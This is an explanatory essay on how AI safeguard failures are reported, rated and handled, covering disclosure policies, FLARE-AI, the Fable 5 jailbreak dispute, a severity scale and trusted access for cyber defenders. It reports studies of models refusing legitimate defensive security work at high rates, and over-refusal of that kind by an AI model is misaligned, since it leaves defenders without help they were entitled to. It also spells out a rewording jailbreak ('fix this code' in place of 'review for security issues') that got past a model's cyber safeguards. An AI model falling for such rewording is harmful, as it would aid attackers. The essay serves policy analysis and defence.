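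Some evaluators set different disclosure rules for different kinds of flaws. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. It counts universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, as security vulnerabilities. This seems sensible, but the policy also requires a security vulnerability to have a specific, feasible fix, and whether a universal jailbreak has one is often disputed.

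### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies drawn from the market researcher Gartner's lists of AI products. About 40% of the companies paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel. Among the companies that build the models, only 8% had no channel.

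A company with a reporting channel may not want to hear about AI flaws. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned such flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies placed some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its public interface | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
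| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that break an ordinary security rule or threaten their own property, and mostly reject reports of flaws in what the model writes. Piao and colleagues found several reasons for rejection in the companies' policies: the model was behaving as expected, the report showed no measurable effect on security, nobody could reproduce the problem, or there was nothing to patch. Google also states in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true of the computer system, but a jailbreak usually harms people who aren't using the model.

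The numbers are small, with the jailbreak figure based on just 11 mentions, and the data stop in August 2025. Companies can also act on AI flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, fixed a prompt injection although its policy never mentioned AI. Even so, the policies clearly don't match the problems reported in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents involving these companies, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Piao and colleagues argue only that companies should track these problems, not that they should pay for the reports.

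Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included some form of legal safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

### Testing models together at DEF CON

DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, has given the two fields a chance to experiment. In 2023 its AI Village invited attendees to attack models from the leading companies. CyberScoop reported that these companies were struggling to test at such a scale or with such a varied group of people. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes the organisers' study of eight models. One lesson was that biases and other social harms are hard to define because they depend so much on context.

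According to Fortune (2024), volunteers at the following year's event tested OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, to work out how to write and share bug reports for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that the organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how it should behave. Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, and an independent panel settled disputes.

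Nearly 500 people took part, and even newcomers found flaws. The organisers were still scathing about the current state of AI red teaming. DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* for that year titles its first major section "AI Redteaming is Bullshit". In Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village, gives the main reason: "documentation for what these models are supposed to even do is fragmented". Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) adds that one-off exercises miss problems that emerge unpredictably, and that the organisers wanted a permanent tracking system like the CVE catalogue.

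The criticism is persuasive, partly because it comes from people who ran the exercise themselves. A hospital scanner that crashes is clearly faulty, even if no document says so. With a language model, the person reporting a problem and the developer can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model's behavior is a flaw, so a reporting channel needs a published statement of how the model should behave.

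### FLARE-AI and the single form

Some of the people behind that event later built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting flaws in any AI system. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, four run by AI developers (one by Anthropic, one by Google and two by OpenAI) and eight run by security bodies such as CERT/CC, public databases of AI incidents and similar organisations. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine employees of AI developers and four people from bodies that coordinate disclosure. They identified five problems and designed the site to address them.

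Researchers often didn't know where to report flaws. Many had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels, and even fewer AI researchers knew about CERT/CC. Basic reporting terms also varied. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared reports with other organisations. FLARE-AI therefore includes a directory of 15 reporting systems that explains when to use each.

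The scope of each system was also unclear. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme. FLARE-AI accepts all reports and sorts them afterwards by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it.

The reporting forms differed in the information they collected. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, had 53. People reporting flaws wanted short forms, but those receiving the reports wanted detail. Developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms had a field only for the model's name. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case.

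Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the flaw reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. So the researcher has to fill in every company's form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The last problem is material that is illegal even to possess, especially images of child sexual abuse. A researcher who attaches such an image as evidence may be committing a crime, and few of the existing systems warned about this. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material. If the answer is yes, it rejects the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

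A researcher might find that a model will help with malware and suspect that a rival model has the same flaw. The researcher fills in one form, naming both models. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests sending it to the two developers, CERT/CC and perhaps an incident database. The researcher can change the recipients, or download the file and send it manually. The site stores nothing by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would attract thieves.

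FLARE-AI connects to the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review each report and contact the affected companies if they think it warrants disclosure. They can also assign a CVE number.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They were confused by inconsistent terms, and they wanted an "unknown" option for things an outsider can't know and a way to attach an explanation to each uploaded file. The team changed the form accordingly. The testers also warned that near-identical reports could flood the system. The sessions couldn't show whether the form leads to more reports or quicker fixes, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and they acknowledge that large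 companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems.

There is little evidence so far that people are using the site. When it opened on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the 2023 DEF CON event, calls the site potentially useful but warns that it could receive a flood of trivial reports and needs a credible organisation behind it.

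Government backing could supply that credibility. In June three members of Congress introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting programme. Knight reports that the institute would also maintain a central database of flaws, and that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

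### The dispute over secrecy

A better form doesn't help if the company won't accept the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies don't respond.

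The terms of existing programmes can be severe. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but may not discuss any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic decides what qualifies, using an internal rubric. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement, which covers all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that participants may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

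They also object to companies grading reports on their own products. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so rating a jailbreak as serious damages their own publicity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several frontier developers, and says that even there the companies dispute how serious flaws are and decide on their own when to fix them. These critics have a grievance, but the published terms support much of what they say.

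Google disagrees with the whole approach. It argues that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that users should report them through the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but had no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples.

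Google may well be right that it can't promise a complete fix within 90 days, and that is a good argument against deadlines. But slow repairs are no reason to refuse a detailed report, because a company can learn from one while it works on a long-term fix. Piao and colleagues nonetheless placed Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI flaw reports because it is clear about what it accepts. That clarity is useful to researchers, but it doesn't help one who has found a jailbreak.

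There are good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak that yields weapons information is dangerous, as are the questions used to test for it. Details of the filters would also help attackers, and if a fix is only partial, the danger can last long after the company has responded. But these reasons don't justify keeping everything secret permanently, which prevents the public and governments from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

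Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower agreement. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies in the meantime. This seems about right, but a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the method from a general description, so someone other than the researcher and the company should settle disagreements about what is safe to publish.

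After the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting such jailbreaks in that model and proposed a scale for rating their severity. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, share it with other companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and it kept the stricter terms of its biological programme.

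Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. That is plausible, but the risks also differ. Defenders can patch the software that a cyber jailbreak helps to attack, but they cannot fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

OpenAI's newer policy covers flaws that AI finds in software rather than flaws in AI models. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October the company set out a five-stage plan for handling these flaws, which lets maintainers decide who learns of them first. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, so developers may be exchanging more in private, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

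### Three designs compared

The options are an open channel run by each company, a paid bounty with selected participants, or an independent clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour the clearinghouse in the medium term. It would check who is submitting, grade reports against a common standard, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and support publication after a limited embargo. Participating developers would fund the rewards.

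| Design | Speed | Safety | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company channel | Quick for that company, but others may never hear | Few people see the details | Low | Staff to read and answer reports |
| Paid bounty | Quick for members, slow for people who must first apply | Tight control, though those who refuse the terms may publish | Low | Staff and rewards |
| Clearinghouse | Extra delay at the start, then everyone hears together | One store of dangerous methods to protect | High, if developers don't control its budget | Permanent experts, secure systems and rewards |

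Whether a clearinghouse speeds up the response to a flaw depends on how many models share it. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and each company needs ten days to respond to a report. If the researcher tells only one company, then over 30 days its model is exposed for ten days and the other three for 30 each, a total of 100 model-days. A clearinghouse that spends five days checking the report before telling all four reduces this to $4 \times 15 = 60$. Total exposure would be lower with any checking delay shorter than 15 days. For a flaw in a single model, the clearinghouse only adds five days of exposure. The numbers are invented, but based on this example it seems better to send flaws in one product straight to the company and shared flaws to the clearinghouse.

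A researcher who contacted all four companies on the first day would do better still, at 40 model-days. That requires four working channels and no agreement that forbids the researcher from using them all. Open company channels are therefore the most urgent of the three designs, and they are also cheap. Bounties make sense as an addition, for hard problems that few people would work on unpaid. A clearinghouse will take longer to set up. The nearest thing to one now is CERT/CC's link with FLARE-AI, though it has no power to make a developer respond.

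Anyone judging a channel, or designing one, can ask these questions:

- Can a stranger find it and send a report without signing anything first?
- Does its safe harbour explicitly cover testing a model's safeguards?
- Has the developer published how the model should behave and what counts as a serious failure?
- Can the reporter describe the method, the model version and how often the method works?
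- Will a person reply by a stated date?
- May the reporter tell other affected developers and the government straight away?
- Can someone outside the company review the severity rating?
- When does the secrecy end, and which details does it cover until then?
- Does the operator publish the number of reports and the time taken to fix them?

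## Rating how serious a safeguard failure is

A company that learns of a jailbreak must decide whether to fix it tonight, next month or not at all, and officials who hear of it must decide whether to step in. Security teams have long had a shared score to help them make such decisions about software vulnerabilities. There was no agreed score for jailbreaks in June 2026, when a dispute over one made a leading AI model unavailable to all its users for nearly three weeks.

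### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Public accounts of their report come mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed it at Anthropic's request.

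*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Moussouris's explanation of the method. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to "review the code for security issues", but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches. The researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same wording to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit.

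Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, and that evening it imposed export controls barring all foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

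Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the finding as a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same code, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

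Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 professionals signed. In an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he accepted that Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual vulnerabilities and write short demonstrations, but said that other public models would do this without any jailbreak. Mythos differs in that it can search an enormous body of code for hours and then build complete chains of exploits, and Amazon did not claim to have got that from Fable 5. Stamos also complained that there was no written standard, whereas when the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again.

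Only some of the government's reasons are public, mostly through unnamed officials. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, and the company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive.

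Anthropic and the experts seem to have rated what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, whereas the government seems to have rated the capabilities that the broken safeguard was meant to block. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the demonstration took no exceptional ability. They can't show how well the same wording would work on harder code, because Amazon used code whose vulnerabilities were already known. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos-class models can find. On the public evidence, the experts have the stronger case, though the government's worry was reasonable enough to justify that test.

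Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more ordinary coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders, and the extra refusals partly support this.

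### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Herrera and Nolan mention press reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, but no developer can supply those. If some jailbreaks will always get through, developers and governments need a way to tell the dangerous ones from the trivial ones.

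Anthropic published a draft scale when it restored Fable 5, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the output contains many false leads, because the attacker then needs expertise to sort through them.
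- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily attackers can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

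If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level. With $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ for the four axes, the procedure is

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ G + B + W + D & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{final level} = \max\big(T(S),\, J\big)$$

$T$ is the conversion from sums to levels, and $J$ is the level that reviewers think the case deserves. Reviewers can therefore raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is alarming in itself, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

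The stop at zero makes sense because the levels are roughly logarithmic. If each extra point multiplies the danger by some factor, adding points amounts to multiplying the dangers. Multiplying the dangers directly would give a score of zero to a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new, however famous it was. Adding points could still give it a high score from the other three axes, so the scale needs a separate rule to exclude it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

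Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4, and a hypothetical jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 9. If somebody posts it online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 12, so the developer has to rate it again even though the model hasn't changed.

The floor rule offers limited protection against a company that wants to play down its own failures, because the company can give lower scores on the axes. The draft is also unclear about whether reviewers may raise a finding that stopped at zero. This matters for Amazon's finding, which involved no capability gain according to Anthropic but which nobody could properly fix according to Moussouris.

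### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a free software library that many programs use to keep logs. The vulnerability let attackers run almost any code on an affected machine. About 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*

In Anthropic's example, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. The example has two versions, one set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the vulnerability, and one set in the present day, when every scanner detects it. The scores below are illustrative and are not Anthropic's own. They follow from the definitions of the axes, again assuming a range of 0 to 4.

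| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because attackers have no other way to find it | 0, because any scanner finds it |
| Breadth | 0, if the technique finds only this vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3, if one or two prompts are enough but the attacker must finish the exploit | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 while confidential, 4 once public | Not scored |
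| Result | Sum of 7, or 11 once public | CJS-0 |

Reviewers in 2021 would probably have raised the level further, because a new critical vulnerability in widely used software is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for doing so. The model's behaviour is the same in both columns, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

Log4Shell is still dangerous despite its CJS-0 rating. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, a guide for security teams, records that in February 2024, more than two years after the disclosure, a widely used forecasting system still gave it about a 98% chance of being exploited by attackers within 30 days. A company with an unpatched server should fix it quickly, but an AI developer gains little by stopping its model from pointing out the problem.

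### Lessons from CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to score software vulnerabilities, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the vulnerability itself, including how an attacker could reach it and what damage would follow, so Log4Shell still scores 10 even though defenders' tools have improved. CJS instead measures how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers can already do.

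CVSS gave companies a common way to rate vulnerabilities, but many of them also used it to decide what to patch first, which it does badly. A hospital can't tell from a score of 9 whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. EPSS, the forecasting system used for Log4Shell, estimates the chance of exploitation from data on real attacks and can reportedly achieve the same risk coverage with an eighth of the patching work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced its CVSS-based patching deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

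CJS considers how soon attackers could use a jailbreak but, like the CVSS base score, leaves out where the affected system is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that can change a company's servers than in a shop's customer service chatbot. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a rival scale that partly fills this gap. One of its four axes is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents' tasks within days. CJS has no axis for depth, so a rater would have to account for that difference under another axis.

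The vulnerability-reporting programme 0DIN uses a different formula, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Forty per cent of the score depends on the share of tested vendors and models that a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on everybody's models therefore scores higher with 0DIN, but it could score lower under CJS if raters decide that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Both approaches are defensible, because a coordinator deciding whom to warn should worry more about a shared flaw, while a single developer needs to know what blocking the technique on its own model would achieve.

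Resilient Cyber warns against every company and regulator inventing its own scale. It would prefer a common one maintained by a neutral body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. OWASP is already developing a score for AI vulnerabilities, and the article's author is a founding member of that project. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the leading developers may be converging on one approach.

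### Who sets the score and the baseline

A shared scale would have narrowed the Fable 5 dispute to one number, though it would not have ended the dispute by itself. Measured against public models, Amazon's finding had a capability gain of zero and was CJS-0. An official who compared it with what attackers could do before such models existed would have scored it higher. Testers could have checked the number within days by giving the same task to other models. CNAS wants NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to routinely reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it.

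Raters also need a rule for which models belong in the baseline, and whether to count them with their safeguards intact. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If raters treat anything a $300 jailbreak unlocks as widely available, the least careful developers' models will lower the severity scores for other developers' failures. It seems better to count only what a tool gives an ordinary user without a jailbreak, and to record the weakness of other companies' safeguards separately.

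Anthropic's draft reports no test of whether different raters reach the same level. The stop at zero makes agreement especially important. Two raters may agree that a jailbreak deserves 4 on each of the last three axes, but if one gives it 1 for capability gain and the other gives it 0, the first gets a sum of 13 and the second gets CJS-0. A trial would be cheap. Raters from developers, security firms and government could score the same few dozen past jailbreaks separately. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same level, and $p_e$ is the share expected by luck, a common measure of agreement is

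$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If raters use five severity levels equally often, they will agree on 20% of cases by chance, so raters who agree on 60% of cases have a $\kappa$ of only 0.5. That would be too low for a score that might determine whether a model stays on the market.

A developer should make the first rating because it knows its model best and can act at once. It shouldn't make the final one, because it has an interest in a low score. Leaving the final rating to the government alone would also put it in the hands of an interested party, given the administration's quarrels with Anthropic. Choosing an outside expert is also difficult. Kahn relays a report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have made matters worse. A standing panel, appointed before any dispute and required to publish its reasons,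 would be harder for either side to dismiss.

Because the baseline moves, ratings can also stay low while attackers gradually become much more effective. Suppose every new generation of public models makes attackers 1.5 times as effective as the last. Each jailbreak of the newest model offers only a 1.5-fold gain over what is already available, so raters might reasonably call each one low. After eight generations, attackers are $1.5^8$, or about 26, times as effective as at the start, though no jailbreak has been rated above CJS-1. An unfixed jailbreak can have the same effect, because once enough people know about it, the help it gives becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

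Freezing the baseline would make the scale useless for its main purpose. A model that finds Log4Shell would still look critical when measured against the tools of 2021, and developers would block work that defenders do every day. Raters could instead publish two scores, one against the tools available now and one against a fixed set from a stated year. Developers would use the current score to decide what to block. Governments and security teams would watch the fixed one, since a steady rise would mean they needed to strengthen their defences even if no single jailbreak had caused alarm.

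## Giving defenders access to powerful models

A severity scale helps a developer decide which broken safeguards to fix first. The developer also has to decide what the safeguards should block, which is especially hard in cybersecurity because so much of the work is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Suppose someone pastes in the login code of a payroll system and asks a model to find a way in without a password. The company's own programmer might ask this before releasing the software, and a thief who had stolen the code might ask it before robbing the company. The two requests, and the correct answers to them, can be identical.

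The difference between defensive and hostile use lies in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a model can't reliably infer either from the prompt. Developers therefore filter requests and also check who is given access.

### How Anthropic sorts requests

Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5's filters classifiers and trains them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

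| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break in with the owner's permission), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
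| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known vulnerabilities, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

Even the prohibited category includes some defensive work. A security team may try to evade its own antivirus software to see whether this triggers an alert. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because answering them would help attackers far more than defenders.

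Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests. If it put the cut-off exactly where requests become dangerous, any small error by the classifier would let a dangerous one through. It therefore leaves a "safety margin" by setting the cut-off at a point where requests are still harmless, and accepts that it will block the harmless requests in between. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so the classifier misses fewer attacks but interrupts more defenders' work.

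### Why most blocked users are defenders

Even an accurate filter mostly blocks innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people use a model for security work, and one in every 1,000 is an attacker. The filter catches 99% of attackers and wrongly blocks 5% of defenders. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each person makes one request. The filter then blocks 99 attackers and 4,995 defenders, so the chance that a blocked user is an attacker is

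$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 2\%$$

Catching every attacker would leave this figure at about 2%, whereas reducing false alarms to 0.5% would raise it to about 17%. The filter may still be worthwhile, even though it blocks about 50 defenders for each attacker, if that attacker would have shut down a hospital. But blocking a defender may also leave a hospital's vulnerability unfixed.

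Identity checks help by separating out a group with very few attackers. Suppose the developer approves 90% of the defenders and only 5% of the attackers. The approved group then has 89,910 defenders and five attackers, and the strict filter would block about 900 defenders in it for each attacker. The developer can instead use a lighter filter for this group, one that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of defenders, and keep the strict filter for everyone else.

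| | Strict filter for everyone | Identity checks and a lighter filter for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders wrongly blocked | 4,995 | about 950 |
| Attackers blocked | 99 | about 98 |
| Attackers who get through | 1 | about 2 |

The checks spare about 4,000 defenders and let in one more attacker. This may still do more harm than good, because the extra attacker gets a less restricted model and could do more damage with it. The result also depends on how well the checks work. If a quarter of the attackers passed them with stolen documents, about six would get through instead of two. An attacker who fails the checks can also try to steal an approved user's account, so account security matters as much as the checks.

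### How often models refuse legitimate work

Models sometimes refuse to help with defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured this using 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect a network from attack. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off unnecessary ways into a machine) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. Most of this work would count as benign under Anthropic's scheme.

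Users who told the model that they had permission got more refusals, perhaps because models treat a justification as a warning sign. Developers can't give this claim much weight, since an attacker can make it just as easily, but it makes little sense for honesty about permission to count against the user. This finding is a good argument for checking identity outside the conversation. The study came out before the newest models and used requests from a student competition, so its percentages may not apply to professionals today. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

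OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for more aggressive security work, such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, and 2.0% with its outer filters removed for approved defenders. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model's own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model, completed 57.3%, and its successor GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

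One sample request was for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, the files that can keep a user logged in. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. An authorised tester might need such a tool, but it would also be useful to a thief.

OpenAI designed this test itself, and it measures whether the model responds, not how good the answer is. A more willing model can still do worse at a task. When OpenAI asked models to find vulnerabilities and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports. Many defenders may therefore benefit more from having fewer ordinary requests wrongly flagged than from a specialised hacking model.

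### Who gets in and who decides

Trusted access means giving vetted defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot the company began in February, two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both companies have since opened applications to a wider group.

| Route | Who qualifies | Who decides | Monitoring |
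|---|---|---|---|
| Invited group, such as the first users of GPT-6 Cyber | A few selected organisations | The developer | Extra identity rules and closer checks on risky requests |
| Checked applicants, as in Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | The developer | Misuse monitoring, with data retention at Anthropic unless an organisation is exempt |
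| Government review, as in Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Anthropic, working with the US government | As for checked applicants, with at most 25 users by default |
| Open release, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone | Nobody, once the weights are public | None when people run their own copy |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. One of them, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. A volunteer maintainer can apply for it by showing a passport or similar document, possibly taking a selfie, and describing the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

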